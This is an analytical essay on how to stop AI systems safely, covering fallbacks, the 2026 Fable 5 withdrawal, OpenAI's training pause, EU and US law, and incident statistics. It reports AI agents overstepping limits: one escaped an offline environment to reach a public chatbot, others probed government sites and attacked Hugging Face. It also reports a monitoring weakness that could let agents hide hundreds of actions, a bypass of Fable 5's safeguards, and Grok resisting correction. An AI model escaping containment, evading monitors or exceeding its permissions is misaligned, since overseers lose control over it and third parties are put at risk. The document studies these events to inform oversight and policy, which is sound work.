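Dependence also affects how sure staff must be before they stop a suspect filter. Suppose a fault would let an attack succeed one day in 100. At installation, a faulty filter causes 120 hours of expected delay a day, a healthy one causes 6, and stopping the filter causes 30. If p is the probability that the filter is faulty, stopping is better when

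120p + 6(1 − p) > 30,

which means that p is above about 21%. Three years later the three figures are 240, 12 and 92, and the threshold rises to 35%. With a well-maintained fallback it would be 18%. Neglecting the older filter therefore gives staff a good reason to leave a suspect AI filter running when they would once have stopped it.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same AI model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme. Perez describes these partners as cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers.

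Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time, the company received the government's order to bar foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the national security concern. According to an Axios headline that Perez cites, the company had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down. Because it could not tell which users were foreign, it cut off everyone, including American organisations that were using Mythos 5 for defence.

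Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tested less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and found that they could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every one could write the exploit. The company had an interest in reaching this conclusion, and the government has not published its order, so outsiders can't easily judge the dispute. But if Anthropic is right, attackers lost little from the withdrawal, while defenders lost the model the company considers best at finding vulnerabilities.

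On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, which had been without it for two weeks. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still working with the government to extend Mythos 5 access to other partners in the US and abroad. It makes sense to restore access first for organisations that protect others, though it would have been better not to cut them off at all. A provider can make such exceptions only if it already knows who these customers are.

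Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout, so customers could switch to Opus 4.8 or another company's model. In its two statements, Anthropic did not report how many customers switched, what the Glasswing partners used instead, or any measured harm.

The harm to the public was probably modest. Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, but it had been out for only three days, and few businesses reorganise their work around a new model that quickly. The Glasswing partners may have lost more. Perez notes that the programme began in early April with about fifty organisations, so some had had two months to get used to such models.

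Even a careful investigation might miss this kind of harm. A vulnerability that Mythos 5 would have found on 15 June might have gone unrepaired until July, but it would cause harm only if an attacker found it first. The best available evidence would probably be the number of vulnerabilities the partners repaired each week before, during and after the withdrawal.

The same month, according to Perez, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A delay can also deprive people of protection, but it doesn't break anything they have already built around the model.

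Fable 5 also came back with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests. The classifier blocks the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming. When it blocks a request, it notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8.

### OpenAI's pause in September

OpenAI's September 2026 pause seems to have caused much less trouble outside the company, because it stopped work that few outsiders relied on. On 20 September, an agent in a training run was searching a supposedly offline copy of the web when it found a gap in the network's filtering and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports that OpenAI stopped that run and then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models.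 Inference means running a trained model.

The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) reports that the company announced the pause hours after disclosing other incidents, in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. The pause was the second in three months, and OpenAI expected to have to "hit pause" again.

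The pause covered only OpenAI's most capable models. Customers probably kept the products they were using, since OpenAI later described restarting only training and internal inference. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that work on customer-facing products had continued during the company's earlier pause, which followed the attack on Hugging Face.

The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the September pause began. OpenAI announced this on 23 October. It now trains its frontier models without internet access and, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, will keep doing so until it considers its safeguards adequate. It has said it will not resume training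 the model that reached the chatbot.

The restart doesn't prove that the environment is now secure. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

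This pause presumably hurt mainly the company that chose it, whereas in June, Anthropic's customers lost a service because of a government order. OpenAI may find later pauses harder. Before restarting, it used teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its closed environments, and they found previously unknown flaws. OpenAI expects that models will soon do most of its security work, "including defending against other models". A pause as broad as September's might then also switch off some of the systems that protect the company.

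### Switching to a weaker model

Safe fallback is a proposal for stopping a dangerous AI model without cutting off the people who use it. The provider temporarily moves them to a weaker model it has more reason to trust, or to software without AI. Most customers reach commercial models through the provider's servers, so the provider can redirect their requests centrally. Someone has to prepare and test the replacement in advance, as with the backup in a Simplex system.

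Suppose a company uses its provider's newest model to watch for cyberattacks, and the provider receives credible reports that copies of this model are working together to launch one. The plan would then work as follows:

1. The provider alerts every customer that uses the model for cyber-defence.
2. It redirects their requests to the older model and changes the instructions to suit it.
3. It becomes quicker to treat unusual activity as misuse, and may move other customers to the older model too.
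4. The company calls in human security staff to support the older model.
5. The provider restores the newest model only after it has investigated the threat and corrected the fault.

Hospitals keep backup generators so that care can continue when the power fails. Supporters of safe fallback want regulators to require similar backups for AI systems, because a provider earns most of the revenue from keeping a dangerous model running while other people bear much of the risk. Good fallbacks would also make it easier for companies to agree to pause their most advanced systems, since fewer customers would be harmed.

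Anthropic already reroutes individual requests to Opus 4.8 when its classifier blocks them, but moving one request is much easier than moving every customer on the same evening. For example, Opus 4.8 might format its warnings slightly differently, and a company's software might then ignore them.

#### Is the weaker model good enough?

A small loss of ability can matter a lot in cyber-defence. If the newest model stops 95% of attacks and the older one that replaces it stops 80%, four times as many attacks succeed. The difference could be larger if attackers still have a model as capable as the one the defenders lost.

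Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in a passage quoted by Willison (2026) that defenders will need powerful AI to secure infrastructure and to protect against rogue agents in real time. He also warns against using this need as an excuse for recklessness. If he is right about the need, an older model may protect well enough for a few days but not for months. The company would have to use those few days to reduce what attackers can reach, for example by disconnecting services it can do without.

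Anthropic's tests suggest that an older model is sometimes enough, since weaker models found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 in the disputed report. But those vulnerabilities were relatively simple, so the tests don't show that the weaker models could replace Mythos 5 on the harder work the Glasswing partners had it for.

#### Does it share the fault?

The older model may also share the fault that led to the stop. Two models from the same company may have learned from much of the same data, and an instruction hidden in a document could mislead both. An intruder who controls the company's servers could tamper with either.

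The June case is a mild example. The government objected that Fable 5 could write an exploit after a user got around its safeguards. In Anthropic's tests, even its small model Haiku 4.5 could write the same exploit. If that ability had been too dangerous for the public to have, moving everyone to Opus 4.8 would not have taken it away from them.

A model from a different company gives some protection against these shared faults, though it may have learned from similar data. It also protects against an order that covers everything one provider sells. But the customer has to maintain a second contract and a second set of instructions, even though it may never need them.

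### When the fallback is a person

Many organisations would rely on people if their AI system stopped, which assumes that those people can still do the work. A study of doctors in Poland, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), gives some reason to doubt this. It compared colonoscopies performed *without* AI at four centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel.

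The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% of 795 patients to 22.4% of 648. The 95% confidence interval for this 6-percentage-point drop was 1.6 to 10.5 points. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Such a drop would matter because a missed adenoma may become cancer. But the study did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, so something else may have changed at the same time. Critics pointed to the workload. The number of colonoscopies in the study, including those done with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, and tired or hurried doctors may find fewer adenomas. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only about 25% of patients, a lower rate than before AI was introduced. This makes a change in workload or patients more plausible, though it doesn't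 rule out an effect of AI.

Three months is also a short time in which to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. The doctors may instead have become less attentive because they were used to the AI marking suspicious spots. If so, a reminder might restore much of their performance, whereas a lost skill would need retraining. The study can't distinguish between these explanations. It is best read as a warning that deserves a larger trial, one that assigns doctors at random and follows them for longer.

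An earlier study, *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014), suggests that airline pilots retain some skills better than others. Sixteen pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. Their hand-flying skills were mostly intact, even if they rarely practised them. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation usually handles, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed.

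If this holds for other work, a hospital should worry less about staff forgetting which button starts the older filter. They are more likely to struggle to tell whether an attack is under way once the AI stops summarising the evidence.

### Fallbacks that need no AI

Perez argues that people should treat failures as normal in complex, tightly coupled systems such as AI agents. He therefore wants both reliable ways to stop these systems and safeguards for when stopping fails, including redundancy and fallbacks that do not depend on AI. Such fallbacks can keep working when a fault or an attack affects several AI models at once, or when a provider's whole service goes down.

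At a hypothetical desalination plant, an AI system controls the pumps and chemical treatment that turn seawater into drinking water. The city it supplies uses 100,000 cubic metres a day, and the plant's tanks hold 150,000 cubic metres of clean water. If the operators stop the AI and have no other way to run the plant, the city runs out of water after 36 hours.

Now suppose the operators can run the plant with fixed settings and hand-operated valves. They need six hours to get started, and they produce only 60,000 cubic metres a day because they leave wide safety margins. During those six hours the city uses 25,000 cubic metres, which leaves 125,000 in the tanks. After that the shortfall is 40,000 a day, so the tanks last another three days. If the city cuts its consumption to 80,000 a day, they last just over six days, and at 60,000 the plant can meet demand indefinitely.

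Running the plant manually works much worse than running it with the AI, but it means rationing water instead of suddenly losing it. The tanks matter as much as the valves because they give the operators time to take over. If the only people who remembered the manual settings had retired and took two days to find, the tanks would be empty before they arrived.

A fallback without AI can't always do the same job. No team of people could check every message entering a large hospital, and fixed rules may miss attacks that an AI has invented. The hospital may then do better to reduce what needs protecting. It could close its outside connections and keep a recent copy of patients' records on each ward, which would do less harm than blocking all traffic. Doctors would still lose access to new results from elsewhere, so the hospital could not work this way for long.

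Organisations should also check that procedures meant to work without AI don't depend on it. For instance, a night nurse might be told to phone the software supplier and reach a support line that runs on the model that has just gone down.

### Testing a fallback

Capacity is the first thing to test, and the test should assume that everybody needs the fallback at once. Suppose one AI provider serves 60% of hospitals and another serves 20%. If the larger one goes down and all its customers switch to the smaller one, the smaller provider's load quadruples. Each hospital could have successfully tested its own switch without revealing this problem. Hospitals can partly avoid it by reserving capacity or by sending only urgent work to the second provider.

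The time to switch should include the time people need to notice the problem and find someone with authority to act. An older filter that starts within ten seconds is little help if the only person allowed to start it is asleep. The desalination plant can tolerate a delay of several hours because of its tanks, but an attacker could do serious damage to a hospital's network in that time.

It is difficult to judge from a diagram whether the two filters are independent, because people often don't think to draw the part they share. The hospital could cut off the AI provider, the login service and the main power supply in separate tests to see whether the older filter still starts. It should also check whether one supplier's bankruptcy or one government's order could remove both filters.

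A single successful drill is weak evidence that a fallback works, and even a year of them leaves some doubt. A fallback that fails one time in five has a 7% chance of passing 12 monthly drills in a row. Some drills should be unannounced, because staff who know the date may update the older filter's rules the day before. Staff should also practise diagnosing a problem, since that is what the pilots found difficult.

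Drills cause delays themselves, because they replace the better system with a worse one. In the example at the start of this section, the expected delay is now 12 patient-hours a day with the AI filter and 54 with the well-maintained older filter. Running the older filter for one full day every month therefore adds 504 patient-hours of delay a year. If the drills keep the older filter's delay at 54 patient-hours a day instead of 92, they prevent 38 patient-hours of delay for each day of a real interruption. They reduce total delay only if real interruptions add up to more than about 13 days a year.

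An hour's drill each month adds only 21 patient-hours a year, and saves more than that if the AI filter is off for more than about half a day. This estimate leaves out the staff's time, but also the benefit of making them readier to stop a filter they suspect. Short drills may not keep people's skills sharp, however. After AI was introduced, the Polish doctors still performed nearly half of their colonoscopies without it, yet their detection rate in those procedures fell. The hospital should therefore measure how well the staff do in each drill, as well as whether the older filter starts.

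## What do laws and standards require of a stop?

A hospital that lets its older filter go out of date probably breaks no law. US rules require hospitals, banks and electricity companies to plan for emergencies, but Perez found none that requires them to be able to deliver their service without AI. Laws written for AI cover stopping more fully, but most apply to the system rather than the people who rely on it.

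### Seven binding instruments out of forty

Perez surveyed forty instruments that govern AI, including statutes, international agreements, technical standards and companies' own frameworks. He counted a stop requirement as binding if it gives an authority the power to order a halt, requires a private party to carry one out, or requires developers to build in the ability to halt. Seven of the forty instruments had a binding stop requirement.

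| Instrument | Who can or must stop what | Must the stop be safe? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | Overseers can halt a high-risk system, its user must suspend it if it may be dangerous, and authorities can take it off the market | Yes, the halt must be "in a safe state" |
| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The head of any central agency can request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body | No |
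| Korea, Framework Act on AI (in force 2026) | A minister can order a company to end a breach of its safety duties | No |
| Vietnam, Law on AI (in force 2026) | Developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and the state can require it | No |
| China, rules on generative AI (2023) | Providers must stop generating illegal content, and regulators can suspend the service | No |
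| China, rules on human-like AI (2026) | Providers must limit or stop a service when they discover a major security threat in it | No, but they must keep records and warn users before a service ends |
| California, AI Transparency Act (2024) | A provider must revoke the licence of a customer who disables the labelling of AI-made content | No |

Only the EU's act, Vietnam's law and Korea's older act address a running AI system. The other four halt a service or one customer's use of it. In California, for example, a customer who loses its licence must stop using the system, but it keeps running for everyone else.

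Korea's older act lets agencies request a stop that companies may have no means of carrying out. The science minister can only recommend that companies build an emergency shutdown function, and the newer act funds research into how one might work. A company that receives a request must comply unless it has "good cause" not to. Danger to patients could plausibly count as good cause, but the exception would only excuse a hospital from stopping its filter, not require it to prepare a safer way to stop.

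Seven out of forty somewhat understates what the law requires. Thirteen of the forty are state laws on companion chatbots, which address much the same problem, and counting them as one makes it seven out of 28. Voluntary standards and company frameworks could not pass because the test was for binding rules. Perez also left out laws on activities that existed before AI, which include some of the most detailed rules on stopping.

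### What is a "safe state" in the EU AI Act?

The EU AI Act is the only one of the seven that requires both the ability to stop and a safe stop. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include AI used in critical infrastructure, medical devices and hiring. Under Article 14(4)(e), the company providing the system must enable human overseers to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state".

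The Act does not define "safe state". If the phrase describes only the AI system, a program that shuts down cleanly, with no command half sent, would comply. If it also covers whatever the system controls or protects, a clean shutdown is not enough. The broader interpretation is probably right, because Article 14's stated aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. This interpretation still leaves open how much harm is acceptable, what that harm should be compared with, and how long the safe state has to last.

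Article 14 also requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". This wording makes sense when cutting a machine off would be dangerous, since it lets the provider design a controlled shutdown instead of an immediate halt. But a provider might also use it to argue that its system is too important to have a stop at all. Regulators should resist that argument, because accepting it would reward companies for making their systems hard to stop.

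A technical standard could settle the question. European standards bodies have been drafting one on human oversight, and the law presumes that a provider who follows a harmonised standard complies with the Act. But as of October 2026, Perez had found no other instrument that defined a safe state or explained how to reach one.

Article 15 comes closest to requiring a fallback. It obliges providers to make high-risk systems as resilient as possible to errors and faults. One option is redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans. Like the vehicle standard's definition of a safe state, the article concerns failures, not deliberate stops.

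None of these duties applies yet. The EU postponed them in the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Cuatrecasas's *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain Articles 14, 15 and 26. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, respectively.

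A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that the European Commission proposed linking the new deadlines to readiness, but the final text set fixed dates instead. Providers may therefore have to provide a safe state before there is agreement on what counts as one.

### When the AI is itself the protection

A safe stop is hardest to provide when the AI is a safety component, which the Act defines as a part that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. A system that monitors the pressure in a town's water pipes would qualify. The hospital's filter probably would not, because the Act's preamble excludes critical infrastructure components that serve only cybersecurity.

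Suppose such a system closes valves before a pipe can burst. In this invented example, there are two bursts a year when the system works properly, five when it has a fault, four when simple mechanical limits take over, and twelve with no monitoring at all.

If the water company begins to suspect that the AI is dangerous even when staff use it as instructed, Article 26(5) requires the company to inform the provider or distributor and the authorities, and to suspend the system. Suspending a faulty system reduces the number of bursts from five a year to four if the mechanical limits are in place, but raises it to twelve if they are not.

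The article contains no exception for this case. The company could argue that the Act borrows its definition of risk from EU product law, which covers only risk beyond what is "reasonable and acceptable" for a product's purpose. A faulty monitor that is still better than none might pass that test. But the company would have to rely on this argument during an emergency, and a court might later reject it.

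The provider can prevent the dilemma much earlier. Article 14 lets it build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the customer to take, and the customer must follow the instructions for use. A provider could therefore make working mechanical limits a condition of using the AI. The Act does not clearly require such a condition, but it permits one, and this is probably the most practical way to give "safe state" a meaning for a safety component.

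### What machinery rules add

The EU's rules for machinery require most machines to have an emergency stop, which must halt the dangerous process as quickly as possible without creating additional risks. The stop has to stay engaged until somebody deliberately releases it, and releasing it must not restart the machine, only allow it to be restarted. The emergency stop must back up other protective measures, not replace them. The rules exempt machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk.

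Much of this would also apply to AI. For example, a rule against automatic restarts would forbid the hospital's watchdog program from restarting a filter that staff had switched off. The exemption would need more care, because a provider could qualify for it by failing to build a fallback.

Regulators have also made rules about what happens after a stop, usually in response to an accident. After the oil train ran away at Lac-Mégantic, the Canadian government prohibited railways from leaving a locomotive unattended on a main track while coupled to loaded tank cars of dangerous goods. When the US aviation regulator ended its grounding of the 737 MAX, it specified the corrections each aircraft needed before flying again. Perez found no AI instrument that specifies who may authorise a return to service, or on what evidence.

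### Proposals in the United States

No US federal law requires developers to be able to stop an AI system. When the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, it used an export-control order.

Section MANAGE 2.4 of NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework calls for mechanisms, and people responsible for them, to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system whose performance or results are inconsistent with its intended use. Superseding a system means putting something else in its place, so the framework allows for a fallback, but it does not call for a safe stop.

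California nearly adopted a binding rule in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, SB 1047. It would have required developers of the largest models to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown" of the training run, the model and every derivative they controlled. Developers would also have had to state in advance when they would carry out a shutdown, and to consider the risk that it might disrupt critical infrastructure.

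#### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. Congress is considering a similar idea in the *AI Kill Switch Act*, which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It would apply to companies that offer others an AI system developed with more than $100 million worth of computing, if they earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down.

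The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules. In writing them, it would have to consider graduated measures, such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities, or moving the operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. It would also have to consider whether such measures might disrupt critical infrastructure. These two provisions are the most useful for making a stop safe, but the department could consider both and still leave them out of the rules.

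The bill would also let the department order a stop after a "covered incident". Such incidents include sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, several kinds of loss of control, and unintended conduct by the AI that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. The order must be proportionate to the incident. This part of the bill doesn't mention backups or the disruption the order might cause.

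After an order, the company would have to preserve the model and its operating data, tell users how the order might affect them, and confirm that it had complied, which the department would then verify. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force while the department took up to five more days to decide. If the hospital in the last section lost its AI filter to such an order and had neglected the older one, the expected delay would rise by 80 patient-hours a day, or 560 over those seven days. As Perez points out, the order would have no time limit and no conditions for resuming.

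TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) says the bill raises concerns about business continuity. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets. Thierer doubts that the government could use a shutdown power quickly enough against a cyberattack. He thinks officials are more likely to misuse it, and that companies would meet the legal minimum instead of competing on safety.

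Thierer is probably right about speed, since the department could act only after an incident and after consulting other officials. Misuse is a danger too, but the government forced June's withdrawal without any such law. The bill would at least require a report to Congress and allow an appeal to a federal court, so the government might face more restraint than it does now.

The bill might not have covered the incident that inspired it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, using an unreleased model. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill excludes structured testing from its definition of a covered incident and applies to systems offered to third parties. As of 26 November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

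A competing bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The secretary could use this power before any disaster, but it applies to development, which few people outside the company depend on. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the bill's sponsor hoped for a hearing in November.

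### How often does anyone stop a harmful system?

Perez also studied real incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near misses. Two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately classified 1,400 incidents. Where they disagreed, Perez applied a set procedure and decided some of the hard cases himself. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

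In 972 of these, or about 80%, nobody interrupted the system. A withdrawal after the harm was complete did not count as a stop. The other 241 incidents ended in various ways:

- Companies withdrew or changed their own systems in 76.
- Government agencies intervened in 58.
- Courts ordered a stop in 41.
- Platforms or cloud providers cut off the system in 34.
- A technical cut-off inside the system worked in real time in 32.

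Only two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system that resisted being stopped. A Cruise taxi drove away from a police officer, and the chatbot Grok kept returning to a political subject after its operators' first attempts to correct it. This low count is weak evidence about future systems, because only about a tenth of the incidents involved AI that acted over several steps with little supervision.

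In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, Perez found that somebody had a way to stop the system but did not use it. In the other 632, a stop was possible but nobody had put it in place. He attributed 506 of these to a lack of legal authority and 126 to a lack of technology. Lack of technology was the more common reason in cases of physical harm (51 of 64) and in cases involving autonomous agents (30 of 35).

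The 80% figure needs some caution because the database collects things that went wrong, so an incident may never appear if an engineer stops the system before it hurts anyone. The classifications are also uncertain. The two models' classifications matched in 80% of cases on how a system was stopped, but in only 60% on whether a stop had been feasible. When Perez rechecked 24 difficult incidents on which the models' classifications had matched, he changed the classification of five.

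The split between law and technology is weaker still. Perez's rules automatically classed deepfakes and similar content on platforms as a legal gap, and both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 legal cases. Counting those 249 cases as technical would lower the legal share from 80% to about 41%. The results for physical harm and agents depend much less on this rule, though they come from few cases. They suggest that for such systems, giving officials the power to order a stop will achieve little unless developers also have to build in a way to stop them.

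The study did not record whether the stops themselves hurt anyone, so it cannot tell us how many of the 241 were safe.

### What developers promise about running models

Developers' own frameworks mostly concern whether to build or release a model. Perez examined four and found that none commits its company to including a way to interrupt a model while it is running.

- *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4) commits it to delay development and deployment as needed in two of three scenarios, which depend on what competitors do. It does not address a model that is already running.
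- *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1) responds to unacceptable risk by withholding a model from release, and makes no provision for one already in use.
- *OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* (version 2) promises to "halt further development" when a model reaches a critical level of capability, until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Against a misaligned model it relies on containment.
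- *Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard* (2022) goes furthest. Developers must describe how to roll a system back or turn features off, and how long this takes to reach every user. But it assumes that these functions exist.

Companies can do more in practice than their frameworks promise. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a rule that OpenAI adopted after the attack on Hugging Face. An AI monitor alerts staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous, and they must pause the activity unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI claims its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It wants to eventually have "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

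Pausing by default is a good rule when staff are unsure, as long as pausing does little harm. It would work badly for the payroll agent if the half hour ran out just after the agent had cancelled Friday's payments. An autonomous shutdown would make this problem more pressing, because nobody would be there to notice the bad timing.

A stop also depends on detecting the danger. According to Axios, Anthropic tested its monitoring ten times on 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring missed the same half of the attacks in all ten tests and caught only eight attacks in all ten.

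### A simple duty or a detailed one?

Lawmakers could require every developer of a powerful system to be able to stop it. A short rule is quick to pass and applies to payroll agents and water systems alike, whereas detailed instructions would differ for each and soon go out of date. A short rule is also harder to evade. If the law demanded only safe stops, an operator could always say that it was not yet safe to stop. The people who passed the trapped man at Davis station could have halted the escalator by pressing the button, without a better procedure.

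But a simple duty leaves too much undecided for systems that many people rely on or that several companies run together. Perez found that no instrument in force requires a coordinated halt at several of the points where an agent can be stopped. The EU AI Act gives four parties a role in stopping a high-risk system: the human overseer, the organisation using it, the provider and a public authority. It specifies whom they must inform, but not who acts first or who confirms that the system has stopped. A company that puts its own name on a system takes over the provider's duties, even though the original developer may still be running the model. The company with the duty to act may then be less able to do so than the developer.

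Perez would therefore require everyone who controls part of a system to maintain a way to stop that part and to agree on a joint plan before deployment. Authorities could order a halt to prevent serious and imminent harm. Each order would have to give reasons, limit disruption to other users, expire unless renewed, and specify the conditions for resuming. Hospitals, banks and utilities would separately have to maintain a minimum level of service during an interruption, such as triaging patients, authorising payments or supplying water.

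An earlier case supports his demand for specific orders and shows that an overly broad stop order can fail in court and still do lasting damage. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A judge blocked this "blanket moratorium, with no parameters" because the government had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The government issued a second order with the same effect, rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

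It seems best to have both duties but keep them separate. The ability to stop should be unconditional, so that nobody can use a missing fallback as a reason to keep a dangerous system running. The duty to have a fallback should apply earlier, before an organisation starts to depend on the system, and only where an interruption could seriously hurt people. A firm whose AI drafts advertising copy would need only an off switch. A hospital would have to show that it can keep its wards running without the filter before connecting it, and again after each major change to its network.

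This would cost money, and a small hospital might reasonably choose to do without the AI. Regulators could limit the burden by setting the minimum separately for each sector, as Perez suggests, and by accepting reduced service for a limited time. They would also have to enforce the minimum with drills.

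## Would a duty to stay interruptible hold back safety systems beyond human ability?

A hospital gives up little by keeping an off switch and a tested fallback when its AI filter is only somewhat better than the older filter. But if a protective system were so far beyond human ability that no person could take over its work, a law that still required every stop to be safe might make it protect people much less well than it could.

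### The argument in six steps

1. People must be able to stop the system at any moment, and every stop must be safe.
2. The system may therefore enter only states from which its fallback can recover.
3. The fallback is a team of people.
4. A system that outperforms people can handle some states that people cannot recover from.
5. It must avoid those states, even when entering them would protect people best.
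6. Part of its benefit is therefore lost, and the loss grows as the system improves.

A duty to stay interruptible can hold a system back. The AI driver in the braking example lost about 13% of its speed because its fallback could only brake. But the argument does not apply to every system that outperforms people, and several of its steps are stricter than they need to be.

Step 1 requires more than the definition of a safe stop, which limits *expected* harm. Suppose that stopping a system usually causes 10 patient-hours of harm, but 10,000 during a manoeuvre that takes up a thousandth of its running time. Stops at random moments would cause an average of about 20 hours, so a limit of 70 would permit the manoeuvre. But people seldom stop a system at random. If they are 50 times as likely to intervene during the manoeuvre, because it looks alarming, the average rises to about 486 hours.

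Step 2 assumes that the system chooses which states it enters, but an attacker can push a network beyond what its staff could handle before the AI has done anything. A sensible duty would let the AI act then and require it to return the network to a state the staff could handle. It would forbid the AI only from choosing to leave the recoverable set.

Step 4 assumes that better performance always leads to conditions that people can't manage. If the Swedish hospitals switched off their breast-screening AI, radiologists would go back to reading every scan twice, which would take longer and find fewer cancers. But as long as the hospitals had kept enough radiologists, the duty would not restrict the AI, because no patient would be in a condition that only the AI could treat. The duty restricts a system when it uses its speed or scale to create conditions that people can't manage.

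Step 6 is right that the duty can reduce a system's benefit, but the loss may be worth accepting. Let c be the benefit lost each year by staying recoverable, q the chance that the system will have to stop during the year, and D the extra harm if it stops from an unrecoverable state. Staying recoverable is better if

qD > c.

If c is 200 patient-hours and D is 50,000, the duty is worthwhile when q is above 0.4%, or one stop in 250 years. q includes crashes and power cuts as well as deliberate stops. A law can exempt a system from people's orders but not from power cuts, so there would be some reason to keep even a system that never made a mistake recoverable. As a system improves, c tends to grow, but D may grow too because people come to rely on the system more.

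### Can another machine be the fallback?

The most direct reply to the argument rejects step 3. Dalrymple and colleagues write that with a safety-critical system "it may not be possible or desirable to simply shut it down". They therefore want a trustworthy backup that can bring the system to a safe state when the main AI is disabled. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a later defence of their proposal, keeps the backup. Software would check whether incoming observations still fit the mathematical model of the surroundings, and if they didn't, it would disable the AI or hand control to the backup.

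In their example, a driverless car may have several levels of backup. Each has to meet fewer safety requirements than the main system and relies on weaker assumptions about the road. Such a backup could react far faster than a person while being much less capable than the main AI. This makes the argument much weaker, because a backup often needs superhuman speed but seldom needs superhuman intelligence.

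A fallback that has to make difficult judgements may need to be another advanced AI, which may have the same fault as the system it replaces. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that several different models could jointly detect malicious inputs, but the calculated benefit of this redundancy depends on the models failing independently.

Language models do not seem to make mistakes independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Agreement was substantially higher between accurate models, and between models with the same developer or base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even after removing the agreement expected from their accuracy alone. Harder questions explained little of the trend,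 and preliminary results suggested that changing the architecture might not be enough to avoid it.

Buying the fallback from a different company may therefore help less than one would hope. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The correlation was almost the same (0.78) on the 414 questions left after excluding those whose answers might have leaked into the training data.

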